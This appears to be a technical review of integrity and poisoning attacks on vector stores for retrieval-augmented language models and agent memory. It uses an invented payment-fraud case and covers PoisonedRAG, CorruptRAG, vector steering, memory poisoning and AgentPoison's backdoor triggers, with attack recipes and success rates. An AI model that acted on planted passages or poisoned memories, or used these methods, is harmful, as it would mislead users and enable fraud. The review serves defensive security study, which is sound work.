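# Integrity of vector stores for retrieval-augmented language models: poisoning, verification and monitoring

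## How retrieval works and what integrity means in a vector store

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that dates from 2020, gives a language model information that it did not learn in training. Before the model answers a question, a program searches an external collection of texts, the corpus, for related passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Organisations now use RAG on financial records, medical notes, legal exhibits and engineering documents, and developers of software agents use it as a memory that the agent consults before acting. The corpus usually sits in a vector store, a database that finds texts by similarity of meaning, whereas an ordinary database mostly looks for exact matches.

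Anyone who can alter that database can change what the model reads, and so what it answers or does, without changing the model or the user's question. Research on this problem deals more with attacks than with defences. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 135 works, 64 of them mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. Of the attacks, 42 place hostile material in the corpus before retrieval, but only four of the defences act first at that point. The survey counts each work once, under its main point of intervention, so the four exclude defences that protect the store as a secondary measure. That counting rule alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

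### From document to prompt

Northmere, an invented manufacturer, has an accounts department that uses an AI agent for supplier payments. The agent answers staff questions from a knowledge base of policies, contracts and supplier notices, and it can prepare a payment for a clerk to approve. The knowledge base includes an eight-page policy on supplier records. Its third page has the rule that most hinders fraudsters: when a supplier asks to change its bank account, staff must telephone the supplier on the number in the signed contract, never on a number in the request.

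The ingestion program first cuts the policy into chunks, short passages that the store keeps and returns as units. A small chunk isolates one rule but may leave out the sentence that explains it. Making chunks larger keeps that context but brings in irrelevant text and uses more of the prompt. If a cut falls in the middle of Northmere's rule, the instruction to telephone ends up in one chunk and the warning about which number to use in another.

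An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that lies near the vectors of texts with similar meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers per chunk and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 produces 1,024, according to *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026), a study of how insiders can hide data in embeddings. Computing embeddings is slow on small machines; *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports about 29 minutes for 950 passages on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. Publishers therefore often send such devices precomputed vectors along with the text, and the device must either use them without checking or recompute them.

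The store saves the vector with the chunk's text and metadata (title, author, date, access rights) and adds the vector to an index, a data structure used to find nearby vectors quickly. Northmere's rule now exists as an original page, a stored text, a vector and an index entry, and the store's normal operation does not ensure that these four agree.

Some weeks later a clerk types: "Delta Castings has emailed us a new account number. Can we pay into it?" The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the store returns the k chunks whose vectors lie nearest to it (the top-k), where k is a small number such as five. In some systems a second model then reorders these chunks. A program pastes their text into the prompt, together with the question and the operator's standing instructions, and the language model writes its answer. The vectors determine which chunks can reach the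 prompt, but the language model receives only the text.

### Why only the angle counts

Stores commonly measure nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

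Suppose the clerk's question has the vector (1, 0), the telephone rule (4, 3) and a passage about postal addresses (3, 4). Both passage vectors have length 5. The rule scores 4/5 = 0.8 and the address passage 3/5 = 0.6, so the rule ranks first. Multiplying the address vector by ten gives (30, 40), but its score is still 30/50 = 0.6 because the extra length cancels out. Turning the original address vector towards the question without changing its length, to (4.8, 1.4), raises its score to 0.96. The address passage then ranks above the rule, although the text of both passages is unchanged.

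Some stores rank by the dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths. This gives the same order when all vectors have length one. Otherwise, length also affects the score, and the tenfold address vector would rank first with a score of 30 against 4. The turn in the example is large, about 37 degrees. A much smaller turn could change the ranking in a real collection, where Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that the right passage is often only a few degrees closer to the query than the next closest passage.

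A vector of 3,072 numbers at four bytes each takes about 12 kilobytes, so a million chunks need about 12 gigabytes. To save space, stores often keep shorter, approximate codes instead, a technique called quantisation. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of a fixed set of levels, such as the 256 levels that eight bits allow. Product quantisation cuts the vector into pieces and records, for each piece, the closest entry in a learned codebook. Binary quantisation keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, which reduces the 12 kilobytes to 384 bytes. A vector rebuilt from any of these codes differs somewhat from the original, so an auditor who recomputes the embedding has to allow for the difference.

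The search is approximate as well, because comparing the question with every vector takes too long. A widely used index, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours in a layered graph. The search starts at a fixed point in the top layer, moves to a neighbour closer to the question, and drops a layer when no neighbour is closer. Other indexes group the vectors into clusters, and the search covers only the nearest few. Either kind can miss a true nearest neighbour, and two indexes over the same vectors can return different lists. *Atlas* (2026), a system for proving search results correct, therefore defines a correct result relative to a particular index rather than the database, and treats whether that index was built properly as a separate question.

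### The five properties

Database researchers have long divided integrity into separate properties. The survey *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (2018) treats the soundness, completeness and freshness of results as separate properties to verify. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) gives exact definitions for looking up a single record: a legitimate writer wrote the returned record, the store skipped no matching record, and the record is the latest version. Integrity in a vector store requires additional properties, because each entry also has a vector derived from its text and a model may act on that text.

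- Known origin: a record, ideally with a signature, shows who supplied the entry and how the pipeline produced it.
- Unchanged content: text, metadata and vector are the same, byte for byte, as when the store accepted them.
- Vector matching text: the stored vector is the one that the agreed embedding model computes from the stored text, apart from rounding and compression.
- Complete and current index: a search can reach every entry that belongs in the store, in its latest version, and no withdrawn entry.
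- Sound content: the text is true and carries no hostile instruction.

A store can have any of these and lack another. Suppose Northmere copied its policies from a shared drive three years ago and took a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each file on arrival. The hashes show that the files have not changed since, but nobody can tell who put them on the drive. The reverse happens when a supplier record names Treasury as its source and somebody later overwrites the telephone number in the database. The origin record is still correct for the original text, but the store no longer holds that text.

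Suppose next that Treasury signs a batch of texts and vectors in which an employee has chosen one vector so that its passage appears in searches where it does not belong. The batch's origin is known, and its bytes have not changed since signing. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that the signature remains valid, because a signature binds bytes to a key and does not verify that a vector encodes its text. Carelessness can do the same damage, for instance when Northmere changes its embedding model but keeps the old vectors for existing chunks.

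Completeness can fail even when every entry is in order. If someone deletes the telephone rule, each remaining chunk still has its signature, its hash and a matching vector. Content can also be unsound in a store that has the other four properties, for example if Treasury itself typed the wrong telephone number into the policy. A program can test those four against something fixed, such as a signature, a hash, a recomputed vector or an inventory. Testing soundness, such as whether Delta Castings really changed banks, requires knowledge from outside the store.

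### Five attacks on one knowledge base

In each of these cases somebody wants Northmere to pay a genuine Delta Castings invoice into the wrong account.

1. An outsider gets a false passage in through an open channel. Northmere lets suppliers upload notices to a portal, and the pipeline indexes them overnight. The attacker uploads a page of "frequently asked questions" which states that Northmere now confirms new bank accounts by email and that no telephone call is necessary.
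2. Someone with database credentials edits a stored passage. The attacker opens the chunk that holds the Delta Castings contract and replaces the supplier's telephone number with another. The clerk follows the policy to the letter and telephones the fraudster.
3. A writer leaves the text alone and changes only its vector. A genuine passage allows suppliers to change their postal address by email. The attacker turns its vector towards questions about bank accounts, so that it comes up first. With several such passages, the telephone rule drops out of the top five altogether.
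4. An operator deletes the right passage or serves an old copy. The company that hosts the store removes the telephone rule from the index, or answers from last year's version, which predates the rule. Everything the agent retrieves is authentic.
5. An authorised writer stores a false passage. An employee in accounts adds a note that a colleague confirmed the new Delta Castings account by telephone on 4 May, which nobody did. In another form of the case the writer is the agent, which reads a forged email and saves its claim as a memory for later sessions.

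| Case | Least access that suffices | What fails | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider's passage | An upload form, or a web page that the pipeline reads | Sound content; also known origin, if nobody logs uploads | Unchanged content, matching vector, complete index |
| 2. Edited passage | Database credentials with write rights | Unchanged content, sound content | Matching vector, if the attacker embeds the edited text afresh |
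| 3. Steered vector | Write access to vectors, at ingestion or in the store | Vector matching text | Sound content; also known origin and unchanged content, if the change precedes the signature |
| 4. Missing or old passage | Control of the hosting service, or delete rights | Complete and current index | The other four, for each entry returned |
| 5. Authorised falsehood | A writer's account, or a text that a memory-writing agent will read | Sound content | The other four |

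An outsider who contributes a passage needs the least access, and published attacks assume no more than that. *InceptionRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add a few documents through open or user-contributed sources but has no access to the system's internal parameters. *DenialRAG* (2026) requires only one document. It assumes that the operator controls the retriever, the language model and the standing instructions, but that the corpus may include content from editors, indexers, third parties and internal contributors. Northmere's portal gives outsiders this kind of access.

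Stolen credentials do not always allow an edit. Wanger distinguishes an insider who can write to the ingestion pipeline, an outsider whose stolen credentials allow reading vectors and running queries, and a user who can only query. The outsider could leak Northmere's corpus but could not change a telephone number, so editing the passage requires credentials that allow writing. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list three positions from which an attacker could steer a vector: a compromised publisher or build pipeline, an insider with a signing key, and a compromised writer to the store. Their attacker knows the embedding model, which is public, and every text the attacker ships must pass content review. That review is no obstacle here because the text is harmless.

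*V3DB* (2026) describes an operator who could cause the missing passage by controlling the corpus, index and execution. Such an operator can skip steps of the search, cherry-pick candidates, or use a stale or mixed snapshot while claiming it is the current version, and the result still looks like an ordinary top-k list. *Atlas* adds that the operator could end the search early. Removing one chunk requires far less control, and someone with the stolen write credentials could probably do it too.

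Access control helps least against false records written through authorised accounts. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, identifies insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified data providers as sources of poisoned data. Prompts matter for agents because an attacker with no account at Northmere needs only to get a text in front of an agent that has one. Xu and colleagues class several published attacks on agent memory with document poisoning because the planted record influences later retrieval, planning or actions.

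Security features in commercial vector stores mainly control who can connect. Wanger reviewed vendor documentation for seven stores (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and the FAISS library) and found no built-in check of vector content, screening for anomalous vectors at ingestion or proof of provenance in any of them. Nearly all had login controls and encrypted connections, but applications that use FAISS must provide both themselves. Wanger proposes a signing scheme to fill this gap and so has an interest in finding one. The comparison also leaves out checks that operators build themselves.

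### Poisoning, prompt injection and training data

Poisoning means adding or changing stored material so that retrieval serves the attacker's purpose. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines it more narrowly: the attacker adds a set of documents to the original knowledge base, D′ = D ∪ D_poi, and leaves the parameters of the retriever and language model unchanged. This definition covers passages planted by outsiders and false documents added by authorised users, but not edited text, vectors altered to steer retrieval, or deletions. That is one reason to examine integrity and not only added documents.

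Prompt injection in the user's own message is a different attack with a different attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's main user and needs only query access. For example, a clerk at Northmere might type an order to ignore the payment policy. This doesn't change the store, so the next clerk's question retrieves the same passages, unless the agent has saved the exchange to memory. Poisoning of training data requires control over part of the data from which a developer trains the model. It changes the model's parameters, so deleting a chunk from the store does not undo it. Once somebody finds and removes a poisoned passage from the store, it stops entering new prompts, but payments already made and memories already saved remain.

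Prompt injection overlaps with poisoning when it is indirect, meaning that the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the system later reads. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that RAG makes this worse because the system inserts retrieved documents into the prompt automatically, and the model may take them for trusted context. NIST attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching a language model through the same channel. A passage can be both poisoning and indirect prompt injection, since poisoning refers to how the text got into the store and injection refers to what it does to the model. The false notice in Northmere's portal contains no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for commands would not detect it.

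OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications in August. It lists prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses as separate entries, according to the summary in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Designers do not always separate these risks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the document-poisoning attack PoisonedRAG to argue that builders of RAG systems prepare for hostile questions from users, while deployed agents face hostile documents already in the knowledge base. At Northmere, a filter on incoming questions would correctly let through the clerk's message about Delta Castings, but it would not check the stored documents.

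## Poisoned documents

A false notice that an outsider uploads to Northmere's supplier portal must meet two conditions for the attack to work. It must rank in the top-k for the clerk's question. Once in the prompt, it must make the model give the attacker's answer, even if other retrieved chunks contradict it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

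The two requirements can conflict. A notice that only repeated the clerk's question would rank at or near the top, but it would give the model no answer to copy. A convincing paragraph about new payment procedures might have too little in common with the question to reach the top five.

### Passages that only get retrieved

Earlier work dealt with retrieval alone. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for passages that would come up for many questions at once, including questions that the attacker had never seen. Their program starts from an ordinary passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces one token at a time. Because it has the embedding model's parameters, it can estimate which replacement most raises the average similarity between the passage a and a set Q of training questions:

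maximise over a: (1/|Q|) × Σ E(q) · E(a), summed over all questions q in Q

E(q) and E(a) are the vectors of the question and the passage. After 5,000 steps the passage reads as nonsense, but its vector is close to the vectors of many questions. To make several passages, the program groups similar questions and builds one passage per group.

Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one such passage reached the top 20. With the embedding model Contriever, a single passage among 2.6 million was enough for 84% of unseen questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches. Small numbers of passages were less effective against other models. For a version of Contriever fine-tuned on labelled search data, one passage worked for only 0.5% of the questions, but 50 worked for 81%. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for each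 of the five embedding models in the main test.

The attacker has to know which embedding model the store uses. Passages built for one model succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions with a closely related model, and on none with a model from another family. They also failed completely against BM25, an older search method that scores a text by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight.

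Nonsense text does little to change a language model's answer. When Zou and colleagues later ran this attack against complete RAG systems, almost all of the retrieved texts were poisoned, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1 to 3% of the questions. An attacker can keep a readable false claim at the start of the passage and optimise only the rest, but the passage is then less likely to be retrieved. When Zhong and colleagues tried this with Contriever, the success rate fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten.

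### Building a text for both conditions

PoisonedRAG, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, gives up on reaching every question. The attacker picks target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a false answer R_i for each, and may add N texts per question to the corpus D. Γ stands for all the added texts, and E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) for the top-k that the retriever returns from the poisoned corpus. The attacker's problem is then:

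maximise over Γ: (1/M) × Σ 𝟙[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ], summed over i = 1 to M

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. The attacker cannot maximize this rate directly because, under the threat model, they have no access to the stored texts or the language model. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text P separately as P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ joins the two parts end to end.

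Part I is meant to satisfy the generation condition. The attacker asks any capable language model for a short passage, about 30 words long, that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives a model the question with that passage as its only context, and asks for a new passage if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took one to three attempts on average.

Part S is meant to satisfy the retrieval condition. In the black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the embedding model, S is the target question, since no other wording resembles the question more closely. In the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's parameters, the attacker can adjust S further, much as Zhong and colleagues adjusted their passages, until the whole text's vector is close to the question's.

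On Natural Questions, the two parts worked better together than alone. Copies of the question always reached the top five but produced the false answer in only 3% of cases. The supporting passages alone produced it in 69%, because only about half of them reached the top five. Joined, the two parts produced it in 97%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the supporting passages were retrieved without the question attached and produced the false answer every time.

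### Five texts among millions

The main experiment used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections. For each question the attacker added five texts, and the retriever returned the top five. The experiment tested eight language models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. In the black-box setting GPT-4 gave the false answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 92% from MS-MARCO, a collection built on Bing searches. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

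The size of the corpus offered almost no protection. When Zou and colleagues reused the questions on a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box attack still succeeded in 94 to 100% of cases. A poisoned text competes only with the few passages that lie near the same question, so millions of passages on other subjects don't affect its rank. For 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, a poisoned text entered the top five retrieved passages in 0.3% of cases and changed none of the answers. An operator who tested Northmere's agent on ordinary questions would therefore probably not detect the attack.

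The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because five poisoned texts can fill the top five results and leave the model nothing else to read. To separate the two conditions, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned texts among the five. Genuine passages did restrain the model, but with one poisoned text among the five, PaLM 2 still gave the attacker's answer to 48% of the Natural Questions targets. The rate rose to 76% with two poisoned texts, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

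Retrieving more texts brings genuine passages back into the prompt. With 50 retrieved texts, of which at most five could be poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The longer prompts also make each answer more expensive.

### One text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that an attacker can rarely plant enough texts to outnumber the correct ones, and that larger numbers are easier to detect. They limit the attacker to one text per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, keeps the copied question as the retrieval part, but the rest of the text states the false answer and describes the correct one as outdated. Genuine passages in the same prompt then look old, and language models tend to give more weight to information that seems recent. In a second variant, a language model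 rewrites the text as connected prose so that it also affects related questions.

| Question set | Texts in corpus | PoisonedRAG, five texts | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG, one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 88–97% | 52–69% | 85–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 93–99% | 60–83% | 84–98% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 89–96% | 55–69% | 85–96% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest black-box success rates across the language models tested. The five-text column comes from Zou and colleagues, who tested the eight models named above. The one-text columns come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. The CorruptRAG column covers both variants. Within each row, the last two columns can be compared fairly with each other, but not with the first, because its results come from different models.

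The gap between the two one-text attacks arose when the model had to choose between contradictory passages, not during retrieval. On Natural Questions, the single PoisonedRAG text entered the top five for 99% of the questions and the CorruptRAG text for 98%. Zhang and colleagues also added more correct texts to the context. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's first variant fell only from 97% to 80%. A defence that relies on genuine passages outnumbering false ones is therefore weak against a false text that explains away the genuine ones.

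Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can get it by asking the system beforehand. Northmere's suppliers cannot query its internal agent, but a supplier who has changed banks before will remember the telephone call and so know the rule. A false notice could then claim that the telephone rule no longer applies. If the agent retrieved both the notice and the genuine rule, the genuine rule would appear to be the older version.

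### Counting mentions as successes

These success rates depend on how the experimenter recognises the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. A reply such as "one source claims that email is enough, but the policy requires a telephone call" would therefore count as a successful attack, even though it would not harm the clerk.

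Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, gave Llama-3-8B a single PoisonedRAG text for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the replies in two ways. A string search for the target answer counted 60 successes. GPT-4o-mini, used to judge whether each reply endorsed the target answer, classed 35 as endorsements and nine as uncertain. For Natural Questions, the string search counted 64 successes and GPT-4o-mini counted 42 endorsements.

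At least 13 of the 100 undefended replies on HotpotQA must have contained the target answer without any attack, because one of the study's defences, an added instruction to treat evidence with caution, reduced the number of string matches by 13 even when the corpus contained no poison. String matching is easy to repeat, but on this question set it cannot distinguish those replies from successful attacks.

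The scoring method matters less when poisoned texts fill the prompt. Zou and colleagues manually checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, with five poisoned texts per question, and counted 92% as successful attacks, compared with 97% by string matching. A model given only false passages is unlikely to mention a claim and then reject it. Where one false text competes with genuine ones, published rates based on string matching probably overstate how often a user would receive the false answer as fact. Even by the stricter count, roughly a third of the HotpotQA questions received the attacker's answer when one text was planted for each.

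### How much of the question the attacker must know

In the experiments above, the attacker knows the question word for word. A fraudster can guess that Northmere's staff will ask about changed bank accounts, but not how a particular clerk will phrase the question. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of different phrasing by having GPT-4 reword the questions after the poison was in place. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

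Rewording a question preserves its whole meaning, but an attacker may know only a few of its words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the question the attacker knew. They used two small scientific collections, SciFact (5,183 documents and 300 queries) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents and 323 queries). Their main test used hybrid retrieval, which merges a ranking by shared words (BM25) with a ranking by vectors. They measured how often a poisoned document reached the top ten results for the query it targeted, and did not generate answers.

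For each of 162 long SciFact queries, the attacker wrote five documents around two randomly chosen words from the query, about a fifth of its significant words. At least one of the five reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, about two fifths, the rate rose to 89.5%. Rates were also high on NFCorpus, but its queries average only two or three significant words, so two words often reveal the entire query. An attacker at Northmere could easily guess "new", "bank" and "account". Whether those words are enough depends on how many genuine chunks also use them, and Northmere's policies on supplier records use them often.

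With the full query, extra documents added little to the chance of a poisoned document reaching the top ten. One poisoned document entered the SciFact top ten every time, and on NFCorpus the rate rose only from 89% with one document to 91% with five. The extra documents did, however, push out genuine evidence. Before the attack, 66% of SciFact queries had at least one relevant document in the top ten. One poisoned document lowered this to 65%, and five lowered it to 55%. Adding more documents therefore still helps an attacker who wants to keep the telephone rule out of the clerk's results.

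Sung and colleagues also planted documents for every query in a collection at once, which made planted documents 22% of the enlarged SciFact corpus and 31% of NFCorpus. Documents written for one query then appeared in the results for others. In one NFCorpus test with vector search alone, documents planted for the query being run reached the top ten for 80.5% of queries. Counting documents planted for any query, the figure was 96.6%, and they took up seven of the ten places on average. A test that checks only for text aimed at the current query would miss part of that damage.

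The collections are thousands of times smaller than a web-scale corpus, and fewer genuine documents compete for the top places in each query's results. The paper describes its conditions as stress assumptions, and the rates don't measure how often working systems are attacked. With BGE-small, a pretrained embedding model, poisoned documents were retrieved because of their similarity to the query, and attaching hostile instructions to the copied query hardly changed the retrieval rate. Poison reached the top ten for every SciFact query with or without the instructions, and for 98.8% of NFCorpus queries with them compared with 100% without.

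That suggests rejecting any document that repeats nearly all the words of the query. Sung and colleagues found that this rule removed the full copies but halved ranking quality for ordinary queries on NFCorpus, because good documents also repeat the words of a short query. A stricter rule stopped most of the four-word documents but made ordinary search almost useless in both collections. Other filters examine what a document claims.

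### Combining vector search with word search

Zhong and colleagues' failure against BM25 points to hybrid retrieval as a defence. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined the two methods as a weighted sum:

score = α × v + (1 − α) × b

Here v is the vector similarity and b the BM25 score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the query, and α is the weight given to v, with the remainder given to b. Suppose Northmere uses α = 0.7. A passage optimised only for its vector might have v = 1 and b = 0.1, and so score 0.73. The genuine telephone rule, with v = 0.8 and b = 0.9, scores 0.83 and still ranks higher. A text that copies the clerk's question could reach 1 on both measures and would outrank the rule again.

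Thornton's attack uses a pair of documents. The first is mostly legitimate and creates a semantic link to the second, which carries the harmful instructions. The main corpus was 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. An attack counted as retrieved only if both documents ranked in the top five. Vector search alone retrieved 19 of 50 pairs, while hybrid retrieval retrieved none at any of three settings of α. Adding keywords from the query to the documents did not help the attacker in any of 25 configurations.

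An attack optimised for both kinds of search got every pair into the top results, in 25 trials at each setting. But Thornton puts its success at 20 to 44%, and compares this with the 38% for vector search to argue that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks harder. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 38% is the share of pairs retrieved, while the 20 to 44% also requires stealth, meaning that the documents appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

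| Attack | Search | Corpus | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector only | Vector | Security, 67,941 documents | 38% | 6% |
| Vector only | Hybrid | Security, 67,941 documents | 0% | 0% |
| Vector and words | Hybrid | Security, sample of 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |
| Vector only | Hybrid | Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

On either measure, the attacker who prepared for hybrid retrieval did better than the original attacker did against vector search, although the smaller corpus may explain part of the gain. In the Wikipedia row, even the simple attack, which hybrid retrieval had stopped completely on the security corpus, put every pair into the top five. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for most harmless queries. That would make discovery more likely, but a clerk could still read the false answer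 in the meantime.

The hybrid results also don't show how often the harmful document was retrieved without its partner. In the vector-only test, at least one of the two documents appeared in 72% of cases, nearly twice the rate for both together, but Thornton doesn't report this figure for hybrid retrieval.

Sung and colleagues also used hybrid retrieval, and a single document containing the query reached the top ten for every SciFact query. Thornton's keyword attack probably failed because the keywords made up at most 15% of a document of over 300 tokens, and because two documents had to succeed together. The evidence supports using hybrid retrieval against texts that an attacker optimised only for vector search. It gives little reason to expect protection against a short text that repeats the question, which is also the easiest kind to write.

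Attackers who use optimised texts still benefit from knowing the store. In a small trial on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor, Thornton first tried texts built for another corpus and embedding model, which failed in all three scenarios. After being rebuilt with the vendor store's own model, the texts ranked first or second in every scenario.

### Newer models and agents

Most of the answer tests above used models from 2024 or earlier. Thornton tested five models, some of them more recent, on 15 scenarios each. Each prompt included both poisoned documents and five harmless ones, so the test skipped retrieval and measured only the generation condition. The documents explained, for example, how to disable a login check.

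Out of 15 scenarios per model, GPT-5.3 produced usable attack instructions in seven, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in eight each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in nine and Llama 4 in 14. The differences among the first four are too small to rank them. The automatic scoring is also uncertain. It was based on patterns and shared words from the harmful document, and a separate judge model gave different results, finding a safety violation in only one of Claude's 15 replies and in 13 of GPT-4o's.

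The scenarios may also make models look more resistant than they would be at Northmere. Developers train models to refuse to help with breaking into systems, so a model can recognise a document that explains how to do it. That training does not help a model detect a false notice that supplier accounts can be confirmed by email, because the notice looks like ordinary office policy.

An agent writes its own search queries, which adds a step between the poisoned document and the answer. Zou and colleagues tested this with ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching until it can answer. The black-box attack succeeded on 72% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO, well below the rates for a system that searches once with the user's own words. The agent's rewording may explain part of the drop, because the question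 copied into a poisoned document matches a reworded query less closely. Repeated searches may also contribute by giving genuine passages more chances to appear. The agent in this test could only search and answer, but Northmere's can also prepare a payment, so a retrieved falsehood could reach the clerk as a completed form containing the fraudster's account number.

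## Poisoned agent memory

An agent with long-term memory both reads from and writes to a store. It saves notes when it finishes a task, and before the next task it retrieves the notes most similar to the new request. The memory is often a vector store like the one that holds Northmere's policies, so the attacks on documents also apply to it. The difference is that the agent writes the notes itself, and it may have just read a forged email.

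### From a passing email to a lasting note

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the cycle in two steps. Before session t, the agent retrieves context c_t for the user's request x_t from the memory that the previous session left behind:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

After the session, the memory system updates the store with the session's record τ_t:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here ρ is the retrieval step, and U covers whatever the system does when it writes to memory, such as extracting facts or merging old entries. The record τ_t includes the agent's tool results. The attacker in this benchmark changes only tool results in one session, not the user's requests, the standing instructions or the memory system.

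Suppose a Northmere clerk asks the agent to summarise the day's supplier emails. A forged email claims that Delta Castings has a new bank account and that a colleague has already confirmed it by telephone. The clerk reads the summary and closes the session, which would end an ordinary indirect prompt injection. But the memory system has saved a note: "Delta Castings, new account confirmed by telephone." Three weeks later, another clerk asks for a payment to Delta Castings, and the agent retrieves the note.

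Once an agent saves a claim from an email to its memory, the claim looks more trustworthy than the email did. The agent was authorised to store it, the text has not changed since, and the vector matches the text. A signature would only confirm that the agent wrote the note. Unless the memory system also recorded which email the note came from, a clerk who later uses the note cannot tell that a stranger supplied the claim.

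OWASP lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk for agents (ASI06). *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a memory system with defences against poisoning, paraphrases the definition as persistent corruption of agent memory that influences future decisions. This definition covers both Northmere's forged email and a malicious agent that writes falsehoods directly into a memory it shares with others.

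Many memory systems extract and paraphrase what they save. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that earlier attacks treated this step as plain storage, although paraphrasing can destroy the exact words an attack depends on. Its own attack disguises those words as a name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite a text. A fraudster planting a false account number at Northmere would hardly need the disguise, because the accounts department needs a memory system that keeps account numbers unchanged, and such a system would probably keep a false one unchanged too.

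*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that aggressive writing to memory and retrieval, which help agents with long tasks, also give attackers more opportunities. Designers therefore cannot simply make the agent save and retrieve less. The paper also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

### AgentPoison: records that wait for a trigger

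An early attack on agent memory required the attacker to have direct write access to it. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few records, each pairing an ordinary request with a harmful action. Each request contained a short trigger phrase. The agent behaves normally until a user's request contains the phrase, then retrieves the planted records and imitates them.

The attacker needs a trigger z that pulls in the planted records whatever else the request contains. A program searches for one, token by token:

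minimise over z: L_uni(z) + λ × L_cpt(z), subject to L_tar(z) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(z) ≤ η_coh

L_uni is the negative of the average distance between requests containing the trigger and the centres of the clusters that genuine records form. Minimising it moves those requests into a part of the vector space with no genuine records. L_cpt is the average distance of the same requests from their own mean, so minimising it packs them together, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A new request containing the trigger then lands in a region where the only stored records are the attacker's. The two constraints require that the agent be likely enough to take the harmful action and that the request remain readable. One trigger works in any request that contains it, whereas PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every question.

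Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the embedding model, although their triggers also transferred well to others. They attacked three agents, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3:

- a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, to which they added 20 records;
- a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, to which they added four;
- EHRAgent, which answers questions about health records, with 700 experiences, to which they added two.

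On average, the agents retrieved only poisoned records for 81.2% of requests with the trigger. The attacker's intended harm, such as a collision, followed in 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which fits the retrieval figure but not the rate of harm. Without the trigger, accuracy fell by less than 1% on average.

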